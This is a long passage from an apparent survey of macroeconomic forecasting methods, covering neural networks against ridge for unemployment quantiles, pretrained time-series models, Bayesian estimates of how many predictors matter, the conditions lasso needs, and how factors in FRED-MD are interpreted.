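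Chi and colleagues are more sceptical that nonlinearity helps forecast unemployment. They forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate from 130 predictors, using neural networks with up to two hidden layers and a ridge-type penalty on the weights. A linear model is a special case of these networks, so they could remove the nonlinearity and keep everything else the same.

They forecast several quantiles of the outcome. The 95th percentile, for example, is a rise in unemployment that should be exceeded in only one month out of twenty, so it measures the risk of a sharp deterioration. They scored each quantile with the pinball loss. For the 95th percentile, this loss is 19 times as large when the outcome is one point above the forecast as when it is one point below. For the median, the loss is the same in both directions.

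They also measured each model's complexity as the variance of its fitted values divided by their variance without any penalty. A complexity of 0 means the forecast never changes, and 1 means no shrinkage.

| Complexity | Median, network | Median, linear | 95th percentile, network | 95th percentile, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5% | −4% | −17% | −27% |
| 0.2 | −6% | −7% | −29% | −28% |
| 0.5 | +3% | +2% | −21% | −24% |
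| 1.0 | +50% | +13% | +30% | +28% |

*Change in loss relative to quantiles of past unemployment changes, one month ahead, 2000–2024. Calculated from the results of Chi and colleagues. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.*

Without shrinkage, both kinds of model did worse than a forecast that ignored the predictors. With heavy shrinkage both did better, and the linear model was about as good as the network. A forecaster who picked the complexity that had worked best in 1980–1999 would have used 0.1 for the network and 0.2 for the linear model, which would have reduced losses at the 95th percentile by 17 and 28 per cent respectively. The standard errors are about 8 and 13 percentage points, so these results do not show that the linear model is better, but they give no reason to prefer the network either.

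The predictors improved forecasts of the risk of a sharp rise much more than forecasts of the median, where none of the gains is more than two standard errors from zero. A study that measures only average accuracy could therefore miss most of the value of a large panel.

The benchmark in this comparison is fairly easy to beat, because it uses neither the panel nor unemployment's own recent past. Chi and colleagues also used only a ridge-type penalty and did not compare it with a factor model, lasso or a tree ensemble. Their results are good evidence for shrinkage, but they don't show that it works better than factors.

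The large nonlinear gains that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found for unemployment are harder to explain. The horizon does not fully explain them, because Chi and colleagues also forecast unemployment a year ahead, and their linear and nonlinear forecasts were again almost identical. The type of nonlinearity may matter. The networks Chi and colleagues used had at most eight units in each layer, and the penalty pulls all the weights towards zero, so they may have missed abrupt changes that a tree can capture with one split. Goulet Coulombe's LGB+, which uses trees, substantially reduced errors in forecasting unemployment before the pandemic.

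### Pretrained models

The newest approach is the time-series foundation model, a network trained on a huge collection of series and then applied to new ones. In an early macroeconomic comparison by Carriero and co-authors, cited by Chi and colleagues, such models did no better than linear factor models or large Bayesian vector autoregressions. A vector autoregression predicts every series from the recent past of all of them, and the Bayesian version shrinks its coefficients much as ridge does.

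Carriero and colleagues report better results with MACROCAST. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, the strongest general-purpose model they tested. They trained it in two stages:

1. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and other patterns. No real data entered this stage, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes it would later forecast.
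2. For each forecast date, they then trained it further on 2,100 panels generated from the data available at the time. They simulated 300 panels from factor models, 500 from Bayesian vector autoregressions and 400 from autoregressions of individual series. They made the other 900 by joining together random blocks of the actual data.

The second stage takes nine minutes, so a forecaster can repeat it every month. In a test on real-time FRED-MD data, MACROCAST beat a one-lag autoregression for about 80 per cent of the combinations of series and horizon, and for 86 per cent of series at the one-month horizon. It also beat Chronos-2 in most comparisons and outperformed a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression.

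This is the strongest recent evidence that a forecaster can improve on both standard approaches. But the percentages only measure how often a model wins, and it can win often by small amounts. A one-lag autoregression is also easier to beat than the four-lag version that Stock and Watson used. MACROCAST learned partly from simulated factor models and vector autoregressions, so its success does not mean that those models describe the economy wrongly. It may do well because it can draw on several of them.

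### Why the rankings disagree

Studies that forecast only inflation and studies that forecast mainly real activity can reasonably reach different conclusions. In Stock and Watson's test, the factor model cut the forecast error substantially for unemployment but did not reduce it for prices. For nearly unpredictable series, such as exchange rates and stock prices, the best forecast is close to the historical average, so a heavily shrunken model will look good even though it uses no helpful information from the panel.

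The panel was less useful for forecasting after 1985, but there was little change in which linear method used it best. Judged by cross-validated errors, the five-factor model beat the autoregression one quarter ahead for more than three-quarters of the series over 1960–2008, but for about half from 1985 onwards. The accuracy of the shrinkage methods relative to the factor model was much the same in both periods.

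The inflation of 2021 is a more extreme case. Stevanović gave the five machine-learning models four lags each of about 128 series, eight principal components and inflation itself, or nearly 550 predictors in all. The models failed despite having both the factors and the original series. The published figure is an average over the five models, so it doesn't show whether ridge, lasso or the random forest came closest to the actual 6.93 per cent.

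Methods that adapt to change did not necessarily help. A model with coefficients that drift over time predicted inflation of only 1.73 per cent, because it had adjusted to the low inflation of 2020. A simple model that gave more weight to past months with similar growth in oil prices predicted 7.82 per cent. The average machine-learning forecast was also below the simple full-sample model's forecast for seven of eight other price indices, and actual inflation was higher than both in every case. These forecasts all cover one year from one starting date, so a forecaster can learn a lot from them about that failure but little about which method is generally best.

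The studies differ in whether they used the data available at the time of each forecast. Chi and colleagues used revised data and ignored the fact that agencies publish different series on different dates. Stevanović used the January 2021 version of the data file, and Carriero and colleagues used a separate file for each forecast date. The choice can matter a lot. Carriero and colleagues note that Ghysels and co-authors (2018) found that macroeconomic variables predicted bond returns much less well with real-time data.

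Data revisions could also affect the ranking. If errors in first releases are largely independent across series, a factor averages most of them away, while a model that relies on a few series does not. Real-time tests should then favour factors and ridge over lasso. The argument is weaker when an agency revises many related series together, as it does when it updates its employment survey.

Whether a forecast looks successful can depend on the benchmark. For unemployment four quarters ahead, pretesting had a median error about 7 per cent higher than the factor model's but roughly 12 per cent lower than the autoregression's.

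The choice between squared and absolute errors became more important in 2020. If a forecast misses by 20 times the usual amount in one month, that month adds as much as 400 ordinary months to the total squared error, but only as much as 20 to the total absolute error. The loss used to train a model also affects its forecasts. Chi and colleagues found that forecasts from least squares became erratic after the pandemic began, while forecasts from models trained on the pinball loss remained plausible.

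**How the inputs enter the model.** Whether the same factors help can depend on the model's design. In *Macro-Aware Time Series Forecasting via Hierarchical Mixed-Frequency Attention Models*, Oliveira, Wood and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to trade 55 futures contracts from 2005 to 2024, and gave some of the networks the first five principal components of FRED-MD. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average annual return divided by its volatility.

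| Network | Trades based on price trends | Trades based on gaps between contract prices |
|---|---|---|
| Market data only | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Market data plus five components | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Components used to find similar past months | 1.99 | 0.91 |
| The same, with the order of the components shuffled | 0.81 | 0.12 |

*Sharpe ratios before trading costs, from Oliveira and colleagues.*

Adding the components to the network's ordinary daily inputs eliminated its profits. The version that worked compared the current month's components with those of earlier months and used the similarities to weight the market data. Shuffling the components over time removed much of the benefit, so the network was apparently using real information about economic conditions.

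Futures returns are a very different target from inflation or output, so these results can't be used to rank methods for macroeconomic forecasting. They also don't settle whether a network should receive factors or the original series, because Oliveira and colleagues describe both versions of the data but report results only for the components. The table does show that the result of a single comparison with and without factors may depend more on the network than on the factors.

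**Chance.** Some rankings differ only because the test samples are short. Suppose two methods are equally good, with normally distributed errors that have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between their mean squared errors over n independent forecasts has a standard error of

2 × √[(1 − 0.95²)/n]

as a fraction of either one's true mean squared error. With 95 quarterly forecasts, about the number in Stock and Watson's test, this is 6.4 per cent, or about 3.2 per cent of the root mean squared error. For any single series, a relative error of 1.014 is well within that range. The median over 143 series is more reliable, but many of the series move together, so it is not the equivalent of 143 separate tests. Forecasts for a year ahead overlap, which makes the uncertainty larger still.

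The problem gets worse as more methods are compared. If ten equally good methods have errors as similar as these, the apparent winner will on average have an error about 3.5 per cent below the mean of the ten. That gap is larger than most of the differences between factor models and linear shrinkage in this literature. The large gains for unemployment are harder to attribute to luck, particularly where they recur across horizons.

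## Whether the data can say which variables matter

Lasso produces a list of series even when the data don't favour that list over others. The two lists that De Mol and colleagues compared for industrial production had no series in common, which raises the question of whether a right list existed. Giannone and colleagues addressed this by estimating how many series belong in the model instead of assuming that the number is small.

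### Estimating the number of series

Their model is a linear regression in which each coefficient is

- exactly zero, with probability 1 − q, or
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ², with probability q.

Here σ² is the noise variance. The probability q controls how many series enter, and γ controls how large their coefficients tend to be, so a small γ means heavy shrinkage. With q = 1, every series enters and the model is ridge regression.

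Giannone and colleagues estimate both q and γ from the data. If the model couldn't shrink coefficients, it could reduce estimation variance only by dropping series, so the results would look sparse almost regardless of how the economy works.

Before seeing the data, they treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so a model with 5 series is as plausible as one with 125. They set the prior for γ through the share of the target's variance that the k standardised series explain:

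R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1)

On average qk series enter the model. Each adds σ²γ² to the predictable variance, and the noise adds σ² to the total variance. Every value of R² is also equally likely under the prior. Suppose 130 candidate series explain a quarter of the target's variance. A typical coefficient is then about 0.05 noise standard deviations if all of them enter and about 0.23 if one in twenty does, and the prior doesn't favour either case.

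An algorithm then draws many models in proportion to their probability given the data. The share of draws that contain a series is its inclusion probability.

To check the method, Giannone and colleagues generated datasets with 100 predictors and 200 observations, in which 5, 10 or all 100 predictors mattered. When the predictors explained only 5 per cent of the target's variance, the estimates of q clustered at zero, so the method tended to find too few predictors. When they explained 25 or 50 per cent, the estimates clustered around the true value, even when all 100 predictors mattered. Lasso was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and the target was highly predictable. When all 100 mattered, it kept far too few because it set many small coefficients to zero.

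### Industrial production and murder rates

For monthly growth in US industrial production, with 130 series and 659 months, the most likely value of q was about 0.23, or 30 series. But Giannone and colleagues found no series that the models consistently left out. If the data had clearly identified which 30 series to use, those would have had inclusion probabilities near 1 and the other 100 would have had probabilities near 0. The data were fairly informative about how many series to use and how much to shrink their coefficients, but much less so about which series to use.

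Collinearity is a likely reason. If five series are so alike that a forecast needs only one of them, each might appear in about a fifth of the models, even though nearly every model contains one of the five. A low inclusion probability can therefore mean either that a series is useless or that it has good substitutes.

The method does find a short list of variables when the data support one. Giannone and colleagues also predicted changes in murder rates in 48 US states, using 576 observations and 284 possible controls. The estimated q was close to zero. Squared income appeared in 65 per cent of the models, another variable in about 10 per cent, and the rest much less often. This was the only clearly sparse case among their six datasets. The datasets also covered economic growth across countries, the US equity premium (the return on shares above that on Treasury bills), individual stock returns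 and court rulings on government seizures of property.

### Imposing a small model

Giannone and colleagues also examined what happens when q is low, as it would be for a researcher who insisted on a small model. Some series were then excluded more consistently, and others became more prominent. A researcher with a strong prior belief in sparsity would therefore see a clearer pattern, but partly because of that belief. It was still uncertain which series belonged in the model, and this uncertainty can matter more for small models because they have fewer series in common.

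Forecast accuracy provides a separate check. For industrial production, a pseudo-out-of-sample test covers 45 years, starting in 1970, and re-estimates the model once a year. The full method averages the forecasts of all the models, weighted by probability. The test compares it with averages of models limited to five or ten series, with ridge, and with single small models. It scores each forecast on its squared error and on the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

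In every application except murder rates, limiting the average to small models generally made forecasts worse. Picking the single most probable small model usually made them even worse. Lasso and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and by small margins. This supports the use of model averages, including random forests, even when the individual models are small.

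They also looked for the model that would have forecast best in hindsight. The full average's mean squared error was 25 per cent higher than this model's for industrial production and 5 per cent higher for murder rates. A forecaster who knew which variables to use might do noticeably better, but 25 per cent overstates the likely gain. They chose the best model from a huge number after seeing all the outcomes, so part of its advantage was luck.

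### How far the result depends on the prior

Giannone and colleagues subtitled their paper "The Illusion of Sparsity". In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) argue that the prior can make a model look dense. A series with a coefficient very close to zero has almost the same effect on the forecast as one that the model leaves out, so a forecaster can't use the data to distinguish them. The series may then appear in many models while contributing almost nothing. In the equity-premium data, for example, two predictors appeared in 46 and 44 per cent of the models, but their coefficients were close to zero and about as likely to be negative as positive.

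Fava and Lopes tested this by adding two series of random numbers to each of five datasets.

| Target | Predictors | Observations | Most likely q | Inclusion of the two random series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 130 | 659 | 0.23 | 12% and 21% |
| Murder rates | 284 | 576 | Near 0 | 2% and 4% |
| Property rulings | 138 | 312 | Near 1 | 20% and 19% |
| Growth across countries | 60 | 90 | Near 1 | 56% and 55% |
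| Equity premium | 16 | 68 | Near 1, but very uncertain | 71% and 48% |

*Estimates of q from Giannone and colleagues, for the original predictors. Inclusion of random series from Fava and Lopes, who drew one pair for each dataset.*

The method performed worst in the two smallest datasets. It did better for industrial production, but an inclusion probability of about a fifth is still almost no evidence that a series matters. If q is 0.23, the average series appears in about 23 per cent of the models, and one of the random series appeared in 21 per cent.

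They then replaced the normal prior on the coefficients with a Student t prior, which makes very large coefficients more likely. In the version with the heaviest tails, only 7 of the 130 series appeared in more than half of the models for industrial production. A forecaster who trusted that prior could reasonably call the model sparse.

The heavier tails also had a drawback. Fava and Lopes generated 68 observations in which 3 of 16 predictors mattered. With every prior they tried, they could identify the right three when these explained about half or more of the target's variance. When the share was about 28 per cent, the heavy-tailed prior led to fewer false predictors, but one of the three true predictors appeared in less than half of the models.

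These results cast more doubt on the estimate of 30 series than on the finding that the right ones are hard to identify. The seven series with inclusion probabilities above one half may not be enough for a good forecast, since the other 123 may together contribute a lot. Fava and Lopes say they do not contradict the original conclusion and agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence.

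Giannone and colleagues describe another case in which their method could mistake a sparse model for a dense one, when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones that are not very correlated with each other. Suppose the target depends only on a series that measures a factor exactly, and the panel also has 129 noisy series that each get a fifth of their variance from that factor. The average of the noisy series has a squared correlation of 0.97 with the relevant one, so a model with 129 small coefficients forecasts almost as well as the true model with one. Giannone and colleagues doubt that this counts as a failure, because the dense model can reproduce the sparse one. That is reasonable if the aim is to forecast, but someone trying to identify the relevant series would get the wrong answer.

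### Sparsity depends on how the series enter

A model can be sparse in one set of variables and dense in another, as in the earlier example of a single relevant principal component. Ordinary data choices can also change how many coefficients a model needs. When output depends only on the gap between a long and a short interest rate, the model needs one coefficient if the panel includes the gap and two if it includes only the rates. Replacing the short rate with the gap leaves a least-squares forecast unchanged, but changes what lasso penalises and can change which series lasso selects.

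A forecaster can make any model sparse after the fact, for example by defining a new variable equal to the fitted forecast. Giannone and colleagues therefore argue that it makes sense to ask whether a model is sparse only if its variables were chosen in advance. They use the original series because the lasso literature does, and because economists are most tempted to interpret models that contain only a few of those series.

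Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter when economists use lasso to select controls for estimating a causal effect. One of their examples is a study of abortion and crime that uses much the same data as the murder-rate application. Some controls were exact combinations of others, so the researcher had to drop a few, and could do so in about three trillion ways. Depending on which were dropped, the estimated effect of abortion on violent crime ranged from −0.11 to −0.22, with standard errors of about 0.1. The least-squares estimate was the same whichever controls were dropped, but it was much less precise.

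Kolesár and colleagues also tested for sparsity by comparing lasso-based results with least squares. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three of their applications, including the crime data. Giannone and colleagues predicted murder rates rather than estimating the effect of abortion, so this does not directly contradict their finding, but it makes the one clear example of sparsity less convincing.

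### Why a factor structure implies many small coefficients

De Mol and colleagues' proof that a factor structure makes every coefficient small in a large panel is a theoretical reason to expect dense models. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, prove a version that allows for weak factors. With one factor of variance 1, the equations are

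y = ρf + ε

x_i = λ_i f + u_i

Suppose the idiosyncratic components u_i are unrelated to one another and to ε, and each has variance s². The covariance between series i and the target is ρλ_i. The best coefficients b must reproduce these covariances, which requires

λ_i × Σ λ_j b_j + s² b_i = ρλ_i

for every series. The solution is

b_i = ρλ_i/(s² + ψ), where ψ = Σ λ_j²

Each series' coefficient is proportional to its loading on the factor, so it is zero only if the factor does not affect that series. As more series load on the factor, ψ grows and every coefficient shrinks.

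With several factors, the result holds even if the factors are weak, as long as ψ keeps growing. It also requires that the idiosyncratic components have no predictive power of their own. If the target were equal to the first series, for example, that series would have a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. In a less extreme case, housing starts might depend on the part of building permits that no common factor explains. Liao and colleagues rule out such links by assumption, so their theorem explains why macroeconomic models could be dense but doesn't establish that they are.

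They also show that identifying the relevant series perfectly may not be enough. If 100 series are relevant and the sample has 120 months, least squares still has to estimate 100 coefficients. With normally distributed predictors, estimating them would add 100/19 (about 5.3) times the noise variance to the expected squared error, so the forecaster would still need to shrink the coefficients.

The proposed solution is to add series of random numbers until there are many more predictors than months, then use the smallest coefficients that fit the past exactly. The random series absorb much of the fit, which shrinks the coefficients on the real ones. The forecast uses only the real series and is averaged over 50 sets of random numbers. The result is close to ridge regression with a penalty equal to the number of random series.

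They tested this on one-month-ahead changes in US inflation, using 102 series from FRED-MD and a rolling window of 120 months. With about 420 random series added, the mean squared error was 11 per cent lower than those of lasso and ridge and about 12 per cent lower than that of principal components. In their simulations the advantage over ridge was no more than about 3 per cent, so the larger advantage here may come mostly from how they chose the amount of shrinkage. Lasso and ridge were almost equally accurate, which gave no reason to prefer a sparse model to a dense one. The results also show that adding a series can improve a forecast even if the series contains no information.

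### What lasso needs to find the right series

Even if only a few series matter, lasso may choose the wrong ones. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give a condition for it to find the right ones in large samples:

1. Regress an irrelevant series on all the relevant ones.
2. Reverse the sign of each coefficient whose series has a negative effect on the target.
3. Add up the results. The sum must be between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant series.

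They call this the irrepresentable condition. If it fails, more data won't solve the problem, and neither will a different penalty.

In their simplest example, two unrelated series affect y, with y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + noise. A third series, x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e, where e is random, has no effect of its own. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the condition fails. A coefficient of 1 on x₃ brings the same amounts of x₁ and x₂ into the forecast as coefficients of 2/3 on each, but its penalty is 1 instead of 4/3. Lasso therefore selects x₃ first and never drops it, even with 1,000 observations. If the effect of x₁ is −2 instead of 2, the sum is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 and lasso can find the right model.

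The condition always holds if every correlation between series is below 1/(2m − 1) in absolute value, where m is the number of relevant series. For 10 relevant series the limit is 0.05, and for 30 it is 0.02. Few macroeconomic panels could meet this limit. The condition can also hold with larger correlations, so Zhao and Yu checked how often it does in randomly generated correlation matrices. With 128 predictors, it held for 43 per cent of the matrices when 16 predictors were relevant, but for less than 1 per cent when 32 were. These matrices lacked the strong common factors of a macroeconomic panel.

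Factors can easily cause a violation of the condition. Suppose ten relevant series all have positive effects and each gets a fifth of its variance from the same factor, with uncorrelated idiosyncratic components. By the algebra above, an irrelevant series violates the condition if the factor accounts for more than 39 per cent of its variance. Broad aggregates such as total employment could well exceed that, because they average out much of the noise in individual industries. Lasso would then tend to pick the aggregate even if only the narrower series mattered.

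Selection can be unreliable even when the condition holds. If every pair of series has the same positive correlation, the sum is always below 1, but with ten relevant series it rises from 0.71 at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.995 at 0.95. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, simulated this case with 100 observations and 200 predictors, ten of them relevant. As the correlation rose, irrelevant predictors entered the model earlier and lasso selected exactly the ten relevant ones less often. The target contained almost no noise, so the problem would probably be worse with macroeconomic data. They propose estimating the factors first and then applying lasso to the idiosyncratic components, which are much less correlated.

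Changing the penalty does not necessarily help. Two common alternatives, the adaptive lasso and SCAD, also need fairly low correlations between relevant and irrelevant predictors, according to *Semi-standard partial covariance variable selection when irrepresentable conditions fail* (2017). *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) says that lasso tends to select many irrelevant predictors because the condition is hard to meet when there are many to choose from.

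This also limits what we can conclude from the simulations of Giannone and colleagues. In their main design, the correlation was 0.75 between neighbouring predictors but only 0.06 between those ten places apart. Zhao and Yu prove that the irrepresentable condition always holds for this pattern. A panel in which a few factors move most of the series is a harder test.

### What a selected list establishes

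Forecasters usually choose the penalty that gives the best forecasts. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, notes that this penalty is smaller than the best one for finding the relevant series, so the model keeps more series. It suggests using lasso as a filter, because one of the models lasso produces as the penalty varies is likely to contain all the relevant series, along with some irrelevant ones. This is useful if only a few series matter. If most series have small effects, as a factor structure implies, there is no short list of relevant series to find.

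A selected list can still show that a few series are enough for a forecast of a given accuracy, which may be useful to a forecaster who would rather monitor ten series than 130. But the list doesn't show that those ten are the only good choice. A simple check is to remove them from the panel and run the selection again. If the new list forecasts about as well, the data contain good substitutes for the original ten, and the forecaster shouldn't claim that those ten in particular drive the target.

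Claims about groups of series are often safer, but counting how often a group appears in the models can mislead. If each series has a 23 per cent chance of entering a model independently of the others, a group of ten will have at least one member in 93 per cent of models by chance alone. The selection of a housing series is therefore weak evidence that housing matters. A clear loss of accuracy when the forecaster removes all the housing series would be stronger evidence, although this test could understate their importance if other groups contain similar information.

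## What a factor forecast says about the economy

When many series carry the same information, a forecaster may be unable to tell which of them matters but can still ask what the information is about. Factors seem well suited to answering this question, because they average out most movements confined to one industry or survey. If the series with the largest weights measure production and jobs, a forecaster would naturally call the factor "real activity".

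### An activity index

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes a factor of this kind, the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, every month. The Chicago Fed (2026) calculates it as the first principal component of 85 monthly series: 23 on production and income, 24 on employment, unemployment and hours, 15 on personal consumption and housing, and 23 on sales, orders and inventories. It then rescales the component to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A value of 0 means the economy is growing at its average rate, and −1 means growth is one standard deviation below average.

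The index's name is probably accurate. All 85 series the Chicago Fed chose measure real activity, with any effect of inflation removed, so their main common movement can hardly be anything else. The name also fits the index's record, since its three-month average fell below −0.7 near the start of each of the eight US recessions since 1967. The March 2008 release put the start of a recession at December 2007. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced the same starting month eight months later.

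This check is only partly independent, because the Bureau relies partly on employment and production, which are also in the index. The Chicago Fed adds that researchers set the thresholds with hindsight, using revised data. Even an accurately named activity index doesn't identify a cause, because it falls both when consumers stop spending and when factories cannot get parts.

### Naming the factors in FRED-MD

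Names are harder to find in a panel that also includes prices, interest rates and share prices. McCracken and Ng estimated eight factors from their 134 series, using data up to December 2014, and named them in three steps:

1. Regress each series on the first factor and record the share of its variance that the factor explains.
2. Add the second factor and record the increase in that share, then do the same for the others.
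3. For each factor, list the ten series with the largest increases and look for what they have in common.

Forecasters also name factors by their largest loadings. This gives the same ranking here, because the increase for each series is proportional to the square of its loading when the series are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated. The sign of the loading also shows whether a series rises or falls with the factor. Unemployment, for example, falls when a factor for real activity rises.

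| Factor | Share of panel's variance | Series it explains best | Share of that series' variance | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | Employment in goods-producing industries | 75% | Real activity and employment |
| 2 | 6.9% | Ten-year Treasury yield minus federal funds rate | 61% | Forward-looking variables |
| 3 | 6.6% | Consumer prices of commodities | 73% | Inflation |
| 4 | 5.1% | Yield on Aaa corporate bonds | 38% | Housing and interest rates |
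| 5 | 4.1% | Five-year Treasury yield | 28% | Housing and interest rates |
| 6 | 3.6% | Output of consumer goods | 23% | Real activity and employment |
| 7 | 2.9% | S&P index of industrial shares | 50% | Stock market |
| 8 | 2.4% | Trade-weighted dollar | 40% | Exchange rates |

*Factors in FRED-MD, from McCracken and Ng.*

The names for the first and third factors are well supported, since each factor explains about half or more of the variance of all ten series on its list. The sixth factor explains no more than 23 per cent of the variance of any series, so the evidence for its name is weak. There are also two pairs of factors in which both have the same name. McCracken and Ng call the second factor forward-looking in one passage and nominal in another, both times because of its link to interest-rate spreads.

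The names of the later factors also change with the data. McCracken and Ng repeated the exercise on four older versions of the panel. The first four factors hardly changed, but stock-market variables belonged mainly to the eighth factor in the versions ending in 2003 and 2007, and to the sixth and seventh in those ending in 2011 and 2013. A forecaster who re-estimates the factors every month therefore can't assume that the same name will fit factor 8 each time.

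Together the eight factors explain 48 per cent of the panel's variance. For 22 series, including property loans and new claims for unemployment benefits, they explain no more than about a tenth, so an account of the economy based on these factors leaves out most of the variation in those series.

McCracken and Ng also compared their first factor with recession dates. Its monthly values were too erratic to be useful, so they added them up over time. The running total classified every recession correctly, but only 67 per cent of expansion months. Because the standardised series average zero over the sample, the total has to end at about zero, so it can't show where the economy is now. Subtracting only the average up to each date fixes this, and this version correctly classified 98 per cent of recession months and 58 per cent of expansion months.

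### Different factors that fit equally well

Even a clear pattern in the loadings doesn't show that a factor is the right one, because the factors are not unique. Fan and colleagues note that multiplying the factors by any invertible matrix H, and the loadings by its inverse, leaves the fit to the panel unchanged.

Suppose every output series in a panel has a loading of 0.8 on factor A and 0 on factor P, and every price series has the reverse. The two factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. A forecaster would probably call them real activity and price pressure. But one can also define

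D = (A + P)/√2 and S = (A − P)/√2

which are also uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Output series load 0.57 on both. Price series load 0.57 on D and −0.57 on S. A rise in D increases output and prices together, as stronger demand would. A rise in S increases output and lowers prices, as better supply would.

Suppose the forecast of output growth, measured from its average, is 0.6A + 0.2P. In a month when A is −1 and P is 1, the forecast is −0.4. In terms of A and P, weak activity lowers it by 0.6 and price pressure raises it by 0.2. In terms of D and S, supply lowers it by 0.4 and demand contributes nothing. A policymaker might respond differently to these two accounts, but the panel provides no basis for choosing between them.

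The data determine only the span of the factors, which is the set of all their linear combinations. The span is enough for a forecast, but Wang and colleagues also associate factors with shocks to demand or supply. To justify that, one needs some further reason to prefer D and S to A and P.

Some economic quantities, such as the common component of a series (the part that all the factors explain together), depend only on the factors' span. Boivin and Ng (2006) mention a core inflation index for the euro area that Cristadoro and co-authors built using four factors from 447 series. If an index measures the part of inflation that the factors jointly explain, nobody has to name each factor. A single-factor model also avoids most of the problem, because only the factor's sign and scale are undetermined.

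### Ways of choosing among the factors

Principal components are unique only because of extra restrictions. In the version Fan and colleagues use, the factors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and for any two factors, the products of their loadings sum to zero across the series. These restrictions determine the factors except for their order and signs, as long as the eigenvalues differ. McCracken and Ng fix the sign of the first factor by requiring it to be positive in January 1961.

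These restrictions are convenient but have no economic content. In the example, A and P always satisfy them, while D and S do so only if the panel has as many output series as price series. With equal numbers, the two eigenvalues are the same and the restrictions don't determine which pair to use. If the eigenvalues are close, a small change in the sample can swap the components or mix them. In FRED-MD, the second and third factors explain 6.9 and 6.6 per cent of the variance, which is close enough for this to be a concern. If real activity and price pressure are correlated, two uncorrelated components can't match both.

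A forecaster can also impose restrictions that give the factors a meaning. With two factors, the forecaster could require industrial production to have loadings of 1 and 0, and consumer prices to have loadings of 0 and 1. These four conditions fix the four elements of H. The first factor is then by definition the common component of industrial production. Its name is clear, but it comes from the forecaster's choice of series, and choosing employment instead of production would give a different factor.

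A forecaster can also look for the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The best-known method, varimax (Kaiser, 1958), selects the rotation that makes the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible, so that each series tends to load heavily on a factor or hardly at all. In the example, the squared loadings on A are 0.64 for output and 0 for prices, while those on D are 0.32 for every series, so varimax selects activity and price pressure. This is not evidence against the other pair, because a change in demand that affects nearly every series produces the kind of even loadings that varimax is designed to avoid.

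The simplest approach is to estimate a separate factor from each group of series. McCracken and Ng note that Ludvigson and Ng (2011) divided a similar panel into eight groups and compared factors from the whole panel with an estimator that uses the groups. A factor computed only from housing series can't turn into a stock-market factor when new data arrive. But group factors are usually correlated, since housing and employment both weaken in a recession. Splitting a forecast between them therefore raises the same problem as splitting it between two similar series. Small groups also average out less noise.

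### Describing a factor with ten series

A principal component gives some weight to nearly every series, so its name usually rests on the few largest weights. Pelger and Xiong (2019), in *Interpretable Sparse Proximate Factors for Large Dimensions*, test whether those few series are enough to reproduce the factor. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the principal components as usual.
2. For each component, keep the largest weights in absolute value, such as the top ten, and set the rest to zero.
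3. Use the remaining weights to compute new factors, which they call proximate factors.
4. Regress every series in the panel on the proximate factors to obtain its loadings.

The last step separates the weights used to build a factor from the loadings, which measure how each series responds to it. Principal components combine the two. Ten series may be enough to measure the business cycle even though the cycle affects all 128. Sparse principal components, a common alternative, add a lasso-type penalty that sets many loadings to zero, which amounts to assuming that most series don't respond to the factor. In Pelger and Xiong's simulations, this assumption made the estimated loadings much less accurate.

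It is easy to see why ten series can suffice. If each gets a share q of its variance from one factor and the rest is independent noise, the squared correlation between the factor and the average of m such series is

mq/(mq + 1 − q)

In the earlier example, ten series with q = 0.2 gave 0.71. The series with the largest weights measure the factor much better than those did. The top ten for McCracken and Ng's first factor have shares between 56 and 75 per cent, and with q = 0.65 the formula gives 0.95. Related series have related noise, so the true figure for a single list would be lower.

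Pelger and Xiong applied the method to 128 series from FRED-MD, from January 1959 to February 2018. They used eight factors and built a proximate version of each from ten series. The proximate factors had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the originals.

| Factor | Name from the ten series | R² with ten series per factor | R² with 20 series per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labour and productivity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
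| 2 | Prices | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Interest and exchange rates | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Interest and exchange rates | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 5 | Housing and interest rates | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 6 | Labour and stock market | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 7 | Productivity and stock market | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 8 | Labour and interest rates | 0.77 | 0.89 |

*From Pelger and Xiong. "Productivity" appears to refer to the panel's output and income series.*

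Each R² comes from regressing one original factor on all eight proximate factors, which together can draw on as many as 80 of the 128 series. The R² values show that the proximate factors together nearly reproduce the span of the originals, but not that the ten series listed for the fifth factor can reproduce that factor on their own.

The factors that are easy to name are all among the first four. The first combines output with employment, as one would expect of the business cycle, and the second is a price factor. The third and fourth are both mainly about interest and exchange rates, so that name doesn't distinguish them. The last four are mixtures, and no obvious economic concept combines labour with the stock market. The three weakest factors are also the hardest to reproduce from a few series.

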